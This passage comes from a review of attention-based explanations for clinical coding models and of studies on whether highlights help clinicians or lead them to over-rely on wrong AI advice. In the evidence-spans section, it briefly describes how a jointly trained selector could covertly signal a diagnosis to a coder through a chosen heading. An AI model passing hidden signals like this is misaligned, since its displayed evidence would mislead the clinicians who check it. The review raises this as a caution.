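How closely the proxy matches DR-CAML depends on the measure. The proxy was excellent at ranking the codes DR-CAML would assign above those it would not, with an AUC of 0.995 over all pairs of notes and codes. Its yes-or-no decisions agreed with DR-CAML's much less well, with a micro-F1 of 0.416. The team notes that the proxy's outputs are not proper probabilities, so a cut-off of 0.5 may suit them badly. The proxy's micro-F1 against the human coders was 0.326, compared with 0.536 for DR-CAML.

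The proxy's explanations also scored better for plausibility, with 65 out of 99 judged informative, compared with 48 for DR-CAML's attention. But these ratings came from a classifier used in place of a clinician. When the team allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the proxy's 95% interval was 39 to 59, which excludes its actual score of 65. They attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of what a clinician would think.

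Each word adds a fixed amount to the proxy's score, so the proxy's evidence exactly determines its own output, but not the code that DR-CAML assigns. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the two models agree on a prediction before using the proxy to explain it. This check is sensible but not enough, because two models can agree for different reasons. The proxy ignores context, as the log-odds weights of Jain and colleagues did, while DR-CAML can take neighboring words into account. A hospital could avoid this problem by using the proxy to assign the codes. The evidence would then determine the code, but the coding would be considerably less accurate.

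### Coding from evidence spans

Large language models offer another option, and *From Documents to Spans* (March 2026) bases coding with these models on short evidence spans. Whether a span determines the code depends on the model's input when it assigns the code. A model trained on spans can still be given a whole note, so training on spans does not by itself show that a span determined the code.

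If the model reads the whole note and returns a code with a supporting passage, it may not have relied on that passage to choose the code. Finding out would require removing the passage from the note and checking whether the model still returns the same code.

If the model receives only the span, the rest of the note can affect the code only through the choice of span. The span then determines the code, which attention over an LSTM or a transformer doesn't guarantee. But the choice of span can still carry information that isn't apparent from its text. Suppose developers jointly train one system to select spans and another to assign codes. The selector could learn to pass on a particular heading whenever the rest of the note suggests diabetes, and the coder could learn to assign a diabetes code when it receives that heading. Training the coder separately, on spans that people have marked,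 would make this much less likely.

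## Whether attention highlights help clinicians and other readers

A highlight that explains the model poorly might still be useful to its reader. Readers might find it helpful, finish their work faster, or catch more of the model's mistakes, and an explanation can do one of these without the others. For example, Baumel's model highlighted "alzheimer's dementia." when it wrongly assigned a code for degenerative brain disease. A coder might well have found that highlight helpful and quickly accepted the wrong code without reading further.

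*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct AI advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Clinicians over-rely on a model when they follow its incorrect advice and under-rely on it when they override its correct advice.

### How readers rate the highlights

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to sort abstracts by study design, such as systematic review or randomized trial. The documents were research literature, not patient notes. The classifier was XLNet, a transformer that the team had fine-tuned on almost 400,000 documents, and its average F1 was 0.97. Each expert labeled 200 abstracts and, after each one, rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the model's predicted probability had been.

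The team compared plain text with three ways of displaying attention: shading behind each word, darker lettering for words with more attention, and a bar of varying length under each word. The experts did not find the highlights particularly helpful. Their average ratings ranged from about 1.6 to 2.6 across displays and document types, while their average rating for the predicted probability was above 4. The type of display made some difference. For systematic reviews, shading scored 2.58 and bars 1.75, although people can usually judge lengths more precisely than shades.

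The experts also rated their workload on scales from 0 to 100:

| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration | Own performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Shading | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Darker lettering | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

The work felt easier to the experts with shading than with plain text, but they thought they performed best without highlights. Carvallo and colleagues suspect this is because the experts were used to plain abstracts. These differences are only suggestive, since the study had five participants and most standard deviations were above 20 points.

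The low ratings may partly reflect how the team calculated the weights. They averaged the weights from all the attention mechanisms in XLNet's last layer, which is a crude summary of how a transformer uses a text. The ratings also measure readers' opinions, not their speed or accuracy, and readers have few mistakes to catch when a model is nearly always right.

Readers have responded better to highlights for medical codes. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, used a transformer coding model with label-wise attention that draws on the codes' descriptions. For each of 3,813 codes predicted from MIMIC-III notes, they took the phrase with the most attention and a few words around it, as was done for the physician's ratings of CAML. They made a second set of snippets using simple models that imitate the coding model, adapted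 from those of Wood-Doughty and colleagues. Six certified coders and two people without coding experience rated the snippets without knowing which method produced each one.

| Source of the snippet | Raters | Highly informative | Informative | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Certified coders | 34% | 29% | 38% |
| Attention | Lay raters | 43% | 36% | 20% |
| Imitating models | Certified coders | 4% | 6% | 91% |
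| Imitating models | Lay raters | 23% | 35% | 43% |

The coders rated 62% of the attention snippets at least informative, compared with 9% of the snippets from the imitating models. Wood-Doughty's team had found the reverse, but their ratings came from a classifier, so the coders' judgments deserve more weight.

The lay raters accepted many snippets that the professionals rejected, so convincing highlights are especially risky for readers who know little about coding. Kim and colleagues conclude that their system still needs professional coders. They did not test whether the snippets made anyone faster or more accurate.

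The added context may also have made the attention weights look better than they were. In one example, for a dental caries code, the phrase with the most attention was "and right heart catheterization", while the words "multiple dental extractions" appeared only in the context after it. A coder who accepted that snippet would be crediting the attention weights for words outside the highest-weighted phrase.

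### Why single words suit long notes badly

Some problems with highlights come from scoring words one at a time. For *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether each stay was longer than the group's median. They explained its predictions with LIME, not attention, but several of the problems they describe affect any method that scores single words.

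In 20 test summaries, deleting the one or two words with the highest scores usually caused a sharp drop in the model's confidence. After three or four words, further deletions made little difference, so several words in a list of ten would hardly matter to the prediction, and a reader would be interpreting them anyway. The words and symbols LIME chose most often included "no", "and", "Your" and MIMIC's de-identification underscores. Word scores also split terms such as "chronic kidney disease" into separate words.

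Miok and colleagues recommend building explanations from larger units, such as phrases, medical entities (e.g. named diseases or drugs) and broader clinical concepts. They suggest that software identify these units before it discards common words. Otherwise, it could drop the "no" from "no fever" and reverse the meaning.

Edin's team found similar problems with attention, which fell on punctuation and line breaks. Larger units would probably make a display easier to read, but Miok and colleagues did not test them. Grouping scores into phrases doesn't make the scores more faithful, and a display of only medical entities would hide any reliance the classifier has on a word such as "Your".

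They also criticize methods that delete words, and this criticism applies to tests of attention that remove words too. They produced 500 versions of an invented note about a patient with chest pain, each with random words missing. For 86 of them, the model still gave a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, even though some were barely readable. This is a fair warning about unnatural text, but the model isn't necessarily wrong to be confident when words are missing. One such version still contained "diabetes" and "nitroglycerin", which may have been enough for the prediction.

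### Whether explanations save time

AI can speed up coding without any highlights. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized crossover trial of a tool that suggested five to seven codes per note. The 15 participants were experienced in coding. The tool cut median coding time by about 46% on longer notes but made no significant difference on shorter ones. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on longer notes and from 60% to 70% on shorter ones, but neither gain was statistically significant. The paper describes no highlighting in the tool, so the time savings are not evidence that attention highlights help. Showing that would require a trial comparing the same suggestions with and without highlights.

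Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system that displays importance scores from attention, although it reads structured records instead of notes. Sixteen clinicians and trainees estimated the risk of death for dialysis patients or the risk of premature birth. They rated the list of important features 81 out of 100 for usefulness, and reported less mental workload and more confidence with the system. But the 12 with usable screen recordings were no faster, averaging 118 seconds per case with the system and 113 without it.

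In a study of eight participants from one hospital, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose for the five senior participants and fell for the three junior ones, but these groups are too small to establish either change. The system included a risk curve and a language model's summary as well as attention scores, so the study can't isolate the scores' effect. Zhu and colleagues define a feature's importance as its contribution to the prediction, but RETAIN's formula shows that an attention score is not a contribution.

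### Whether readers catch wrong predictions

In one experiment that measured all three outcomes, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024, *Fool Me Once?*) showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, with AI suggestions that were right 70% of the time. The suggestions came alone, with a heatmap over the image, with a written explanation, or with both, depending on the set of X-rays.

| Explanation | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray |
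|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 39.6 |
| Written explanation | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Both | 2.05 | 43.1 |

Participants liked the written explanations best, but the explanations slowed them down and made them worse at rejecting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2 points lower with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points lower than with both together. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions when averaged over all cases, so the average alone would not have shown this problem.

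Three radiologists had also rated how medically correct each explanation was. Participants were most likely to agree with wrong advice when the written explanation was mostly correct, about 10 points more likely than if they had seen no explanation. This matters for highlights in clinical notes because a highlight always shows text that really is in the note. The sentence about Alzheimer's dementia was true, and it still led to the wrong code. The effect may not be the same size for highlights, because readers of a note can check the surrounding text.

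However, readers may not check for errors. *EndoExtract* (2026) describes a tool that pulls data from ultrasound reports and highlights the evidence. A main worry in the design workshops was that highlighting could falsely reassure people, encouraging them to skim and miss errors. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

In other experiments, explanations mostly made people more willing to agree with advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of incorrect advice did not change significantly (40.0% to 37.7%). The combined score for appropriate reliance improved, but the paper cautions that this doesn't mean people got better at telling good advice from bad.

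Jabbour and colleagues (2023) studied 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a biased model shown with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them recognize the bias. That drop is the combined effect of the model and its explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves reduced accuracy.

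Some evidence suggests that highlights can help. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which experts who saw highlighted image regions were more likely to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a clinician study with a similar result, but it also found over-reliance when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Expertise seems to matter too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. This fits the generous ratings from Kim's lay raters.

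Few studies can explain such differences. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed this research and found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. Its clearest result was that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

A system can withhold doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Inaccurate predictions made their treatment decisions worse, and hiding those predictions undid part of the damage. But with the predictions hidden, clinicians left more of the patients who needed treatment untreated.

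### Explanations based on medical concepts

No controlled study appears to have tested whether ontology-based attention helps clinicians or leads them to accept wrong predictions. The closest experiment used Doctor XAI, which draws on the ICD hierarchy but not on attention. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, asked 28 healthcare workers, mostly nurses, to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack before and after seeing the AI's advice. They measured how far each person moved toward it:

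$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|F - I|}{|A - I|}$$

Here $I$ is the first estimate, $F$ is the final one, and $A$ is the advice, which was always 100%. Someone who moved from 40% to 58% would score 0.3. The median score was 0 without an explanation and 0.31 with one. But most participants found the explanation unsatisfying and did not report more trust in the system. One doctor said it made the decision "more of a lengthy and arduous process".

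The model had correctly predicted a heart attack for every patient, so moving toward its advice was always an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the same explanations would have led people to accept a false alarm.

The most encouraging result comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Its system explains its melanoma predictions by pointing out features of the skin lesion that dermatologists look for. Among 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. However, the dermatologists saw the same 16 images first without explanations and then with them, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images a second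 time.

Wrongly detected concepts can also lead people to reject a correct prediction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found this with models that first detect concepts and then predict from them, on tasks outside medicine. Letting people correct the concepts may have reduced the problem. Clinical software makes such mistakes too, as when MetaMap labeled "mom" a quantitative concept. A fair trial of ontology-based attention would therefore need to include wrongly matched concepts as well as wrong predictions. It would also need to compare the display with ordinary word highlights from the same model.
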